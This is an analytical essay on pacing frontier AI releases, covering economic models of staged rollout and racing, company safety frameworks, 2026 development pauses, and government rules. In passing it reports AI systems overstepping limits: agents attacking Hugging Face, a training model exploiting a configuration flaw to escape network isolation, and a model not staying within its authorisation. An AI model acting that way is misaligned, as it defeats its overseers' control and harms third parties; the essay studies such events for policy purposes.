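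A developer can learn from use without exposing everyone to a model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers a developer who can try a model on a limited number of people before deciding whether to release or withdraw it. If m people take part, the chance of learning something useful is (m/κ)^a, where κ is the number needed for certainty and a is less than 1. With a = 0.5, a trial with 1% of κ has a 10% chance of learning something useful, and a trial with 25% has a 50% chance. The first few participants are therefore the most informative, and a small trial is always worth running if the only alternative is to hold the model back entirely.

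That assumption suits a fault that many users would encounter, but it is too optimistic for very rare failures. A small trial would reveal almost nothing about them, and one with ten times as many participants would be almost ten times as likely to discover such a failure.

In this model, the developer also chooses a larger trial than society would want and releases some models that society would withdraw, because it bears only a small part of the harm to others and tends to be more optimistic about the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of such a limited rollout. But their small trial is safe because they assume, as in the worked example, that harm to others is proportional to the number of users. It would not be safe if one participant could cause a disaster.

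### A limit on how fast a release can grow

Most releases allow both kinds of learning, since some dangers appear as more people use a model and others appear as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyzes the two together. At each date, a company chooses how widely to deploy a technology or how far to develop it. This level can rise but never fall. A higher level brings society larger gains if the technology is good and larger losses if it is bad, and nobody knows at the start which it is.

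The company learns by doing when it raises the level, and learns by waiting when it keeps it the same as time passes. The two can interact, because a side effect may appear only after many people have used a technology for long enough, in which case neither a large short trial nor a small long one would reveal it.

If society gets a benefit or loss v, the company gets g(v), where g is an increasing convex function and g(0) = 0. Because a convex function curves upwards, the company gains disproportionately from good results or bears less of the loss from bad ones, which makes it more willing to gamble than society is. It also knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does.

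Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which sets a maximum level for the technology at each date. The company pays nothing if it stays within the maximum and faces an unlimited penalty if it exceeds it. The maximum limits how much the technology can grow in each period. The regulator uses what it has learned so far to set the maximum at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself.

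Their first theorem concerns the worst case. The regulator does not know what the company knows or how much it likes to gamble. Across all the possibilities, no other rule guarantees society a better result than the adaptive speed limit does. The proof has two parts:

1. If the company has no private information, the regulator can do no better than to choose the path itself. That puts a ceiling on what any rule can guarantee.
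2. If the company stays below the limit, it must value the chance to hold back in case of bad news. Society is more cautious than the company and values that chance at least as much, so it does not lose on average when the company chooses to go slower.

The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule among those with the best guarantee against both kinds of uncertainty. Under a time-consistent rule, the regulator never reaches a point where it could replace the rest of the rule with one that is sometimes better for society and never worse. A complicated tax might have the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator could later have good reason to change it, and a company that expected the change would adjust its behaviour.

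Both theorems apply only if a regulator can see the level and enforce the limit, and they cover one company, not several in a race. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee may also perform poorly on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not calculate a limit for AI or say who should set one and how anyone would enforce it.

In a staged release, the level could be the number of users. If that number could grow at most tenfold every two weeks (an invented figure), a model could go from 10,000 users to 100 million in eight weeks. Such a limit would add only weeks to a release, but it would give the developer four chances to stop. The developer would lower the next maximum after bad news and could raise it after reassuring evidence. A limit on users would not help if a model escaped from a laboratory before it had any users.

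Koh and Sanguanmoo do not call for a general halt. They consider the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, so it hardly refutes their view, but an adaptive limit should become tighter after an event like this.

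Waiting can reduce a danger as well as reveal it. In an extension of the model, a bad technology can become a good one as people develop safeguards, vaccines or laws. A higher level of the technology does not speed up this change and may slow it down.

The benefit of waiting depends on how people use the time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) separates two kinds of risk in developing AI. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however slowly it arrives. State risk builds up each month that a model of a given capability exists. A company that slows its research takes the same steps but spends longer in each dangerous state, so it is safer only if safety research improves enough in the meantime.

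In Gan's main scenario, a company at full speed has a 75% chance of permanently losing control of its AI. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces this to 51%. The best plan he tested that also slowed capability research was less than one percentage point better. These percentages follow from his judgements about the model's inputs, so they are not forecasts, and slowing down looks better under some other assumptions. But they illustrate how a company could get most of the benefit of a delay by doing more safety work instead.

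### Time to prepare

People outside the company also need time to adapt to a new model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it is available. For example, a company adapts when it trains its staff to recognise AI-written phishing emails, whereas a developer that makes its model refuse to write them is changing the capability.

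Society can adapt at three points. It can make harmful use harder or more costly, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. For example, a company could hide its employees' contact details from phishers. Society can also defend itself so that an attempt fails, for example by limiting how many employees can open sensitive files. Or it can remedy the damage after an attempt succeeds. For a cyberattack on infrastructure, the researchers suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

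Adapting to a new risk takes time, because people have to identify it, choose a response, carry it out and check that it works. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, but warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. Falling behind even temporarily could be serious if it allows permanent damage.

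People can begin some of this work before a dangerous model is public. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding software flaws. It is harder to tell when society has done enough. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring readiness by defining the shock that society has to withstand and then identifying the capacities it would need. Without such a measure, a developer cannot know whether society has had enough time to prepare.

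Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for this work an adaptation buffer. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* page defines it as the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that making the most of these buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous AI from spreading at all.

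Falling costs support her view that capabilities will spread. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even so, limiting their spread took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

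The buffer before open models catch up may be short. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Anthropic estimated 6 to 12 months for models of the Mythos class. A general estimate may be wrong for a particular skill, since an open model can match the best closed models in conversation and still be well behind in hacking.

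Four months is enough for software makers to patch many flaws if they have the staff. A hospital might need a year to change its procedures, and most countries take many times longer than four months to pass a law. The buffer also helps only if people know it has begun. OpenAI's public warning about Astra on 7 August gave defenders some notice. If a company kept a similar ability secret, the buffer would run out without defenders knowing it had started.

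The time open models take to catch up limits what one developer can achieve by waiting. If an open model with the same dangerous ability appears after four months, a company that holds its own model back for a year protects the public from that ability for at most four months. But releasing a model may help followers catch up, because they can train on its answers. Waiting might therefore delay them too, though it is hard to predict by how much.

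### Availability and use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that a model's use can lag far behind its release, because organisations take a long time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A model can become available to a million companies overnight without being used to run any power stations. If they are right, society may have much more time to adapt than release dates suggest.

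Astra's release gives some support for this, since Enterprise customers received the model switched off. After an administrator enables it, a company still has to connect the model to its systems, train its staff and decide who is responsible for errors.

Wider evidence on adoption is mixed. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users show how quickly people will try a new technology, but a weekly user may use it only for simple tasks such as finding recipes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the first uptake of AI as faster than that of any earlier technology, but with no visible effect yet on the economy as a whole. Companies could be slow to build AI into their work, or this could be the normal start of a large change, since electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably. The paper also notes an argument that history may be a poor guide,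 because a very capable AI system could help to install itself.

Slow adoption protects against some disasters. A fault in the model cannot stop a hospital that has not connected it to anything important, and a company that introduces AI one department at a time may find the fault before it spreads. For this kind of harm, how quickly critical services come to depend on the model matters more than how quickly it is released.

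Slow adoption gives almost no protection against misuse, because misuse does not require wide adoption. A criminal does not need an administrator's approval or have to retrain a workforce.

Slow adoption can even help attackers, because the organisations that need to defend themselves are often slow to adopt new models. An attacker can try a model on the evening of its release, while a water company may need months to approve it, test it and fix the flaws it finds. Giving defenders the model first narrows this gap only if they have enough people to act on the results, and some open-source maintainers did not have enough during Project Glasswing.

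## Developers' own release rules under competition

Delaying a release gives society time, but the decision to delay rests with the developer, which also sells the model. The largest developers have written rules for this decision, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework sets release gates, which are decision points that a model may pass only if specified evidence is good enough. How well these gates protect the public depends on what evidence the company demands and whether it will hold back a model that falls short while a competitor launches.

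### From test scores to a launch

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI designed the framework to address the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above California's threshold.

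The decision has four steps:

1. **Testing.** Staff run automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They use a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it.
2. **Capabilities Report.** The Safety Advisory Group reads the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.
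3. **Safeguards Report.** If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, match each one to a safeguard, and give evidence of how well the safeguard works and how much risk remains.
4. **Decision.** The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership then decides.

The last two steps depend mostly on judgement, whereas the first two are partly based on numbers. Under the framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI sets a target for each safeguard, but the framework sets no minimum for it. So an outsider who learns how often Astra refused requests in a jailbreak test can't tell whether the model passed comfortably or barely. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the independent critic ailabwatch called the 2025 version clearly better than the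 old one, but argued that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment".

Under this framework, a limited preview can itself count as a safeguard, because staff may argue in a Safeguards Report that the people with access will not misuse the model. That argument fails once anyone can subscribe, so the company then needs evidence that the model resists jailbreaks or that monitors will catch misuse in time. The framework requires a new assessment when a change in deployment makes the old reports inapplicable. It lists fine-tuning, new features and the release of weights as examples, but not a larger group of users, although that may matter just as much. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

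OpenAI added safety reviews before release after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Even a model that never reaches customers must now pass at least one review before OpenAI's own staff use it for practical work.

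### What the companies must show before access widens

Anthropic took a similar approach in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied each level of danger to a set of safeguards. The company promised not to release a model until the safeguards for its level were in place. The current version, in force since February 2026, relies more on risk reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and its measures against them. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also calls for a safety case for each critical level of ability a model has reached. A governance body within the company must find the safety case adequate before general release.

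All three companies therefore want evidence about what the model can do and an argument that the safeguards are adequate, but none of them needs an outsider to accept that argument. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised outside testing only where it thought a deployment warranted it and testers were available. It went further for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company undertook to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model's hacking ability before deployment. This commitment does not itself give the evaluators a veto over release.

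In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025, independent graders gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, the highest grades among the seven companies assessed. The index covers the companies' safety work as a whole and predates the changes of 2026.

### Two companies and a safety threshold

A company that intends to follow its own sensible release rules may still fear that a rival will gain from its caution. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two firms that care only about profit would act cautiously anyway.

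At every moment, each firm in their model chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, meaning research on controlling AI and society's readiness for it, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed always outruns it. If the leading firm's capability is no higher than the safety threshold, there is no danger. Once it is higher, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

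e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β, which is smaller, how much it loses from its rival's.

The firms can either race, always moving at full speed, or pace, where the leader waits near the safety threshold while the follower catches up and then both advance at speed g. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the true, changing hazard does. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own.

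| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the two values | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

The two limits come from the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of its own. If the hazard is lower than that, both firms do better by racing, even though they may lose everything. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down.

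Between these limits, both firms would prefer pacing but can be stuck in a race. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the firms discount the future at a rate of 3, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Measured against the initial rate of profit, two level firms would each get 0.400 from pacing and 0.345 from racing. But a leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets only 0.340 if the rival never slows down, so it will wait only if it expects the rival to join it in pacing.

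Pacing is easier when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher or firms are more patient. It is harder when it starts late, and if safety is already far behind, the leader keeps racing because a pause would be long and its existing models would remain dangerous throughout.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. In an extension of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag L, when the rival deploys what it has built. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival responds. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating becomes worthwhile under the paper's formula once L exceeds about 0.6. At a lag of 1, cheating is worth 0.410, while pacing is still worth 0.400. If the hazard is above the upper limit, firms can sustain pacing at any lag.

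Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI companies, so we can't tell from the model whether OpenAI and Anthropic are in the middle range. The model also leaves out some of what happened in 2026. In the extension, hidden AI models create no danger until they are deployed, but the one behind the Hugging Face attack was dangerous before deployment. Safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a company in the model gains nothing by moving staff to safety work. The model also has only two firms, so it omits the possibility that a third could spoil an agreement between the others.

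In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back only if it thinks a disaster is likely enough and close enough to threaten its own profits. If two companies underestimate the hazard, they will race even when pacing their releases would be more profitable. The model counts only lost profits, so a company that also cared about the people harmed would hold back sooner.

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also spread responsible practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators. But Amodei also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which leaves less time to apply the good practices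 its lead helps spread.

### Rules that bend when a rival moves

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

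One reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if everyone can already get dangerous help from another company's. The public announcement would also let outsiders see when OpenAI uses the clause. But the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer at the frontier. A company could meet it with safeguards only slightly better than very poor ones, provided it judged that the total risk had barely changed. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version goes further in one respect, since it states that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

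Anthropic loosened its rules more directly. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company's new policy had dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the two-firm model, it had promised to slow down regardless of what its rival did, but now it would do so only when it was well ahead.

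In an earlier case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having fully defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024, and that its current rules did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Those rules did not include the detailed warning tests it had also promised. A revision can be an honest correction, since Anthropic wrote the first policy before anyone had experience with one. But a commitment does little to constrain a company that can revise it shortly before it becomes difficult to keep.

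A similar question is whether OpenAI kept its own rule with Astra. Its 2025 framework told the company to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after its public warning about Astra, it was still rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had paused work that fell short of its new security controls, but not all work on Astra. Those controls may have amounted to the missing standard, and the formal designation came only in September. But outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept the rule, because the published framework didn't include the standard when the rule might have applied.

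Faster releases can also leave less time for testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months previously. In the framework it published that month, OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often than ever and so needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies. Automated tests can find known dangers quickly, but they are less likely to find faults that take an expert several weeks to notice.

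### The delays of 2026

If competition always won, companies would not delay profitable models. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times.

| Developer and time | What stopped | How long | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Mythos-class models | About four months | Preview for selected partners from April |
| OpenAI, August | Some frontier training | Two weeks, with one large run held until 28 August | Launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
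| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Launch of GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Sale of existing models |
| Anthropic, by 30 November | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Sale of existing models, including Fable 5.2 |

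The 11-day stop followed an escape on 20 September. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that a model in training used a configuration flaw to get around its network isolation and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had set no end date for the pauses in August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there".

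OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished flagship model that it had planned to launch in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI stopped the rollout over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised. Google then launched Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, before GPT-6.2 Astra was ready. This is the best evidence so far that a company's own release rules can hold back a model under competition.

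Anthropic's statement of 30 November included four measures, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, but headlines about a "pause" did not distinguish between them. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. It also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

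Anthropic still sells and improves its models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out three weeks before the November one. The pause on general release applies to newer models, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards too weak to prevent misuse. The delay in pretraining will affect the public only later, since models go through training and testing before they go on sale.

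The companies used some of the time for security work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had brought in monitors meant to alert its safety and security teams to worrying activity within 30 minutes, and to pause the work automatically if staff could not resolve the alert in that time. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November the company was moving more than 100 other employees, including senior leaders, off the teams that build its models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Anthropic would have had little reason to take so many people off its next product if it only wanted good publicity.

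The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days for everyone, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's own trial. Fourteen days would give staff time to run tests and notice obvious faults, but not faults that are slow to appear, such as the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about these delays comes from the companies. Tech Trenches, a technology newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to continue. The newsletter complains that outsiders can't verify the 14-day wait either, because safety research is exempt, Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities work, and it has not promised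 to publish a log of what the new model was used for.

The newsletter also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The prospectus described a choice to delay pretraining for more than a month to protect the weights from theft, and presented it as a risk to investors. Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei presented the delay as a step towards a safer pace, with better alignment as a second purpose. However, Tech Trenches concedes that the prospectus makes it less likely that he invented the delay for the essay, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

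Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay, but a major index was adding the stock at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy it. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing.

Companies do not always report bad news promptly. KTVU notes that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test. Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

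In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with access like an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment about pace and compared it to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and would report incidents. They could look up the planned start of a training run, or check which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. Neither task requires deciding how much safety is enough, so an evaluator can more easily confirm that a pause took place than that it was long enough.

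Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators, but the evaluators do not see or publish everything. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, praises both companies for admitting evaluators, but says that the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality". Companies want to protect trade secrets, and full access is expensive and inconvenient.

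These limits also matter for the two-firm model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could make cheating less attractive by shortening the lag before a rival learns of hidden progress, but this requires the rival to learn what the evaluator has seen. An evaluator that must keep a company's progress secret may still protect the public somewhat, but competitors will have to guess how fast that company is moving. Publishing a few agreed measurements, such as the date a new model first exceeded a set score, could give competitors the information they need without revealing how the company built the model.

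### Costly pauses and convenient ones

A company may delay a model because the model is dangerous, or because it is unfinished, behind schedule or short of computing power. Whatever the real reason, the company gains by saying the model is dangerous. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that one critic on social media accused Anthropic of simply missing its schedule and calling the result restraint.

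To tell a sincere pause from a convenient one, it is more useful to ask what the company gave up at the time than whether the delay hurt it overall. In the model, pacing is profitable for a firm whose rival does the same, so even a sincere pause can pay for itself. A pause is costly at the time if, while rivals are free to move, the company withholds something customers would have bought or halts work its next product depends on. A convenient pause comes when the company has nothing ready to sell, or leaves its most profitable products untouched.

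By this standard, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a sacrifice, and outsiders can partly confirm it because that version never appeared. Anthropic's four months of holding back Mythos also look like one, since the model was working and partners were already using it. Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months, though he is judging his own company's sacrifice. The pretraining delay is harder to judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time partly to set up new computing systems that protect the weights. A company that was only waiting for new systems might also have started late.

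If a company that pauses a release names the test for resuming in advance and lets an outsider judge the result, it can't easily resume just because a competitor has launched. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorisation, but published no score that the next version had to reach. Anthropic has made general release depend on better safeguards against misuse, but has not published a target either.

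A pause may still be working even if other companies launch models during it. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader, and only then do both firms slow down. Google's releases in October and November would fit that pattern if Google was behind, but they would fit an ordinary race equally well. Observers could tell the two apart only once the companies were level and each knew it.

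In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend its pretraining delay, which Amodei has said it will do if it is not satisfied with its progress. Extending the delay while competitors launch new models would be stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks. If pretraining begins on schedule, outsiders will need an evaluator's account of what has changed since November to know whether the delay achieved anything.

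## What governments can require or stop

In January, Anthropic will judge for itself whether its training delay has achieved enough, because no US law sets a test. Governments do have rules for frontier models, but those rules have gaps. California requires developers to publish a great deal but gives no official the power to stop a launch. The US government has suspended one model and delayed another with almost no published rules.

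Five questions bring out the differences:

1. What triggers a duty: training a model, using it internally, releasing it, or reaching a certain number of users?
2. What evidence must the developer produce?
3. Who checks the evidence?
4. Who can block the release?
5. How quickly must the developer report and the authority act?

A single flaw can make an otherwise sound rule ineffective. For example, a duty that begins at release comes too late to prevent an attack during testing, and a power to recall a model after a six-month inquiry offers little protection when subscribers get the model within a day.

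### Rules already adopted

| Rule | Trigger | Evidence | Who checks it | Who can block release | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a model with systemic risk in the EU | Tests, risk assessments, safeguards, incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission, which can also order a recall | Developer notifies within two weeks; no deadline for blocking |
| California SB 53 | Developing or deploying a frontier model | Published safety framework, report on each new model | No approval needed; the attorney general can sue | Nobody under this law | Report by deployment; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
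| California SB 813, with AB 1405 | Choosing to have an audit | Audit of the controls that state law requires | Registered or state-designated auditors | Nobody under these laws | Auditors must register by 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing frontier models, for large companies | Published safety framework, incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody under this law | In force from January 2027; incidents within 72 hours |
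| Illinois SB 315, as Amodei describes it | Developing frontier models | Disclosure of safety procedures, tests and critical incidents | The public and researchers | He describes disclosure, not blocking | Reports follow critical incidents |
| White House Accord | Signing it | Internal controls and outside assessments | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company | No deadline |

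The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of these authorities. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

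Developers do not need the European Commission's permission to launch a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice under which they send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, but the office does not have to approve the report first. If a model goes from selected companies to the public in two days, the Commission will almost certainly still be gathering evidence when consumers get the model.

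SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. The law therefore covers internal use, the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

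The developer also writes most of the evidence. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and has a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that a company could satisfy a law with one document while making its real decisions under another. He wants independent auditors to check risk reports, but does not know how to specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't game.

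New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires developers to report incidents faster than California's law does. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

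*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the Californian and New York laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported all three because it was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He wanted the government to test frontier models as it tests aircraft, and to block or reverse the release of any that failed.

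California's newest laws regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may assess whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. A separate voluntary tier gives some organisations a state credential.

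Developers don't have to hire these auditors, but an audit can reduce their legal liability if their AI does harm. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to meet some deadlines about a year early and appointed experts to recommend stronger measures. His order raises the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch", so California may still fill some of the gaps in the table.

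The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September, covers training and deployment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

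Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. The companies are to agree on standards themselves. A company could keep every promise in the Accord, receive a highly critical audit and still release the model, although its board would find the decision hard to justify. The text says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

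### Whether duties grow with the number of users

A developer that opens a model to consumers takes on millions of unvetted users but hardly any new legal duties. The AI Act applies once the developer first offers the model on the EU market, whether to one bank or to everybody. SB 53 requires its report when a developer first gives a new model to outsiders, unless the outsiders' main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A preview in which companies use the model for ordinary work therefore probably triggers the report, and nothing further is due when consumers get access.

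The EU code of practice comes closest to requiring developers to reassess a model's risks when they release it more widely. Signatories must update a model's report if a material change in its use undermines their case for accepting the risks. Extending access from vetted security teams to the general public could qualify, but the developer initially decides whether it does.

Two EU rules do count users. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training fell below the computing threshold. One factor is the model's reach. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is also a factor, but the Act sets no threshold for it. A model with 40 million consumers and few business customers would therefore not meet the presumption, even though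 one that served 10,000 small firms would.

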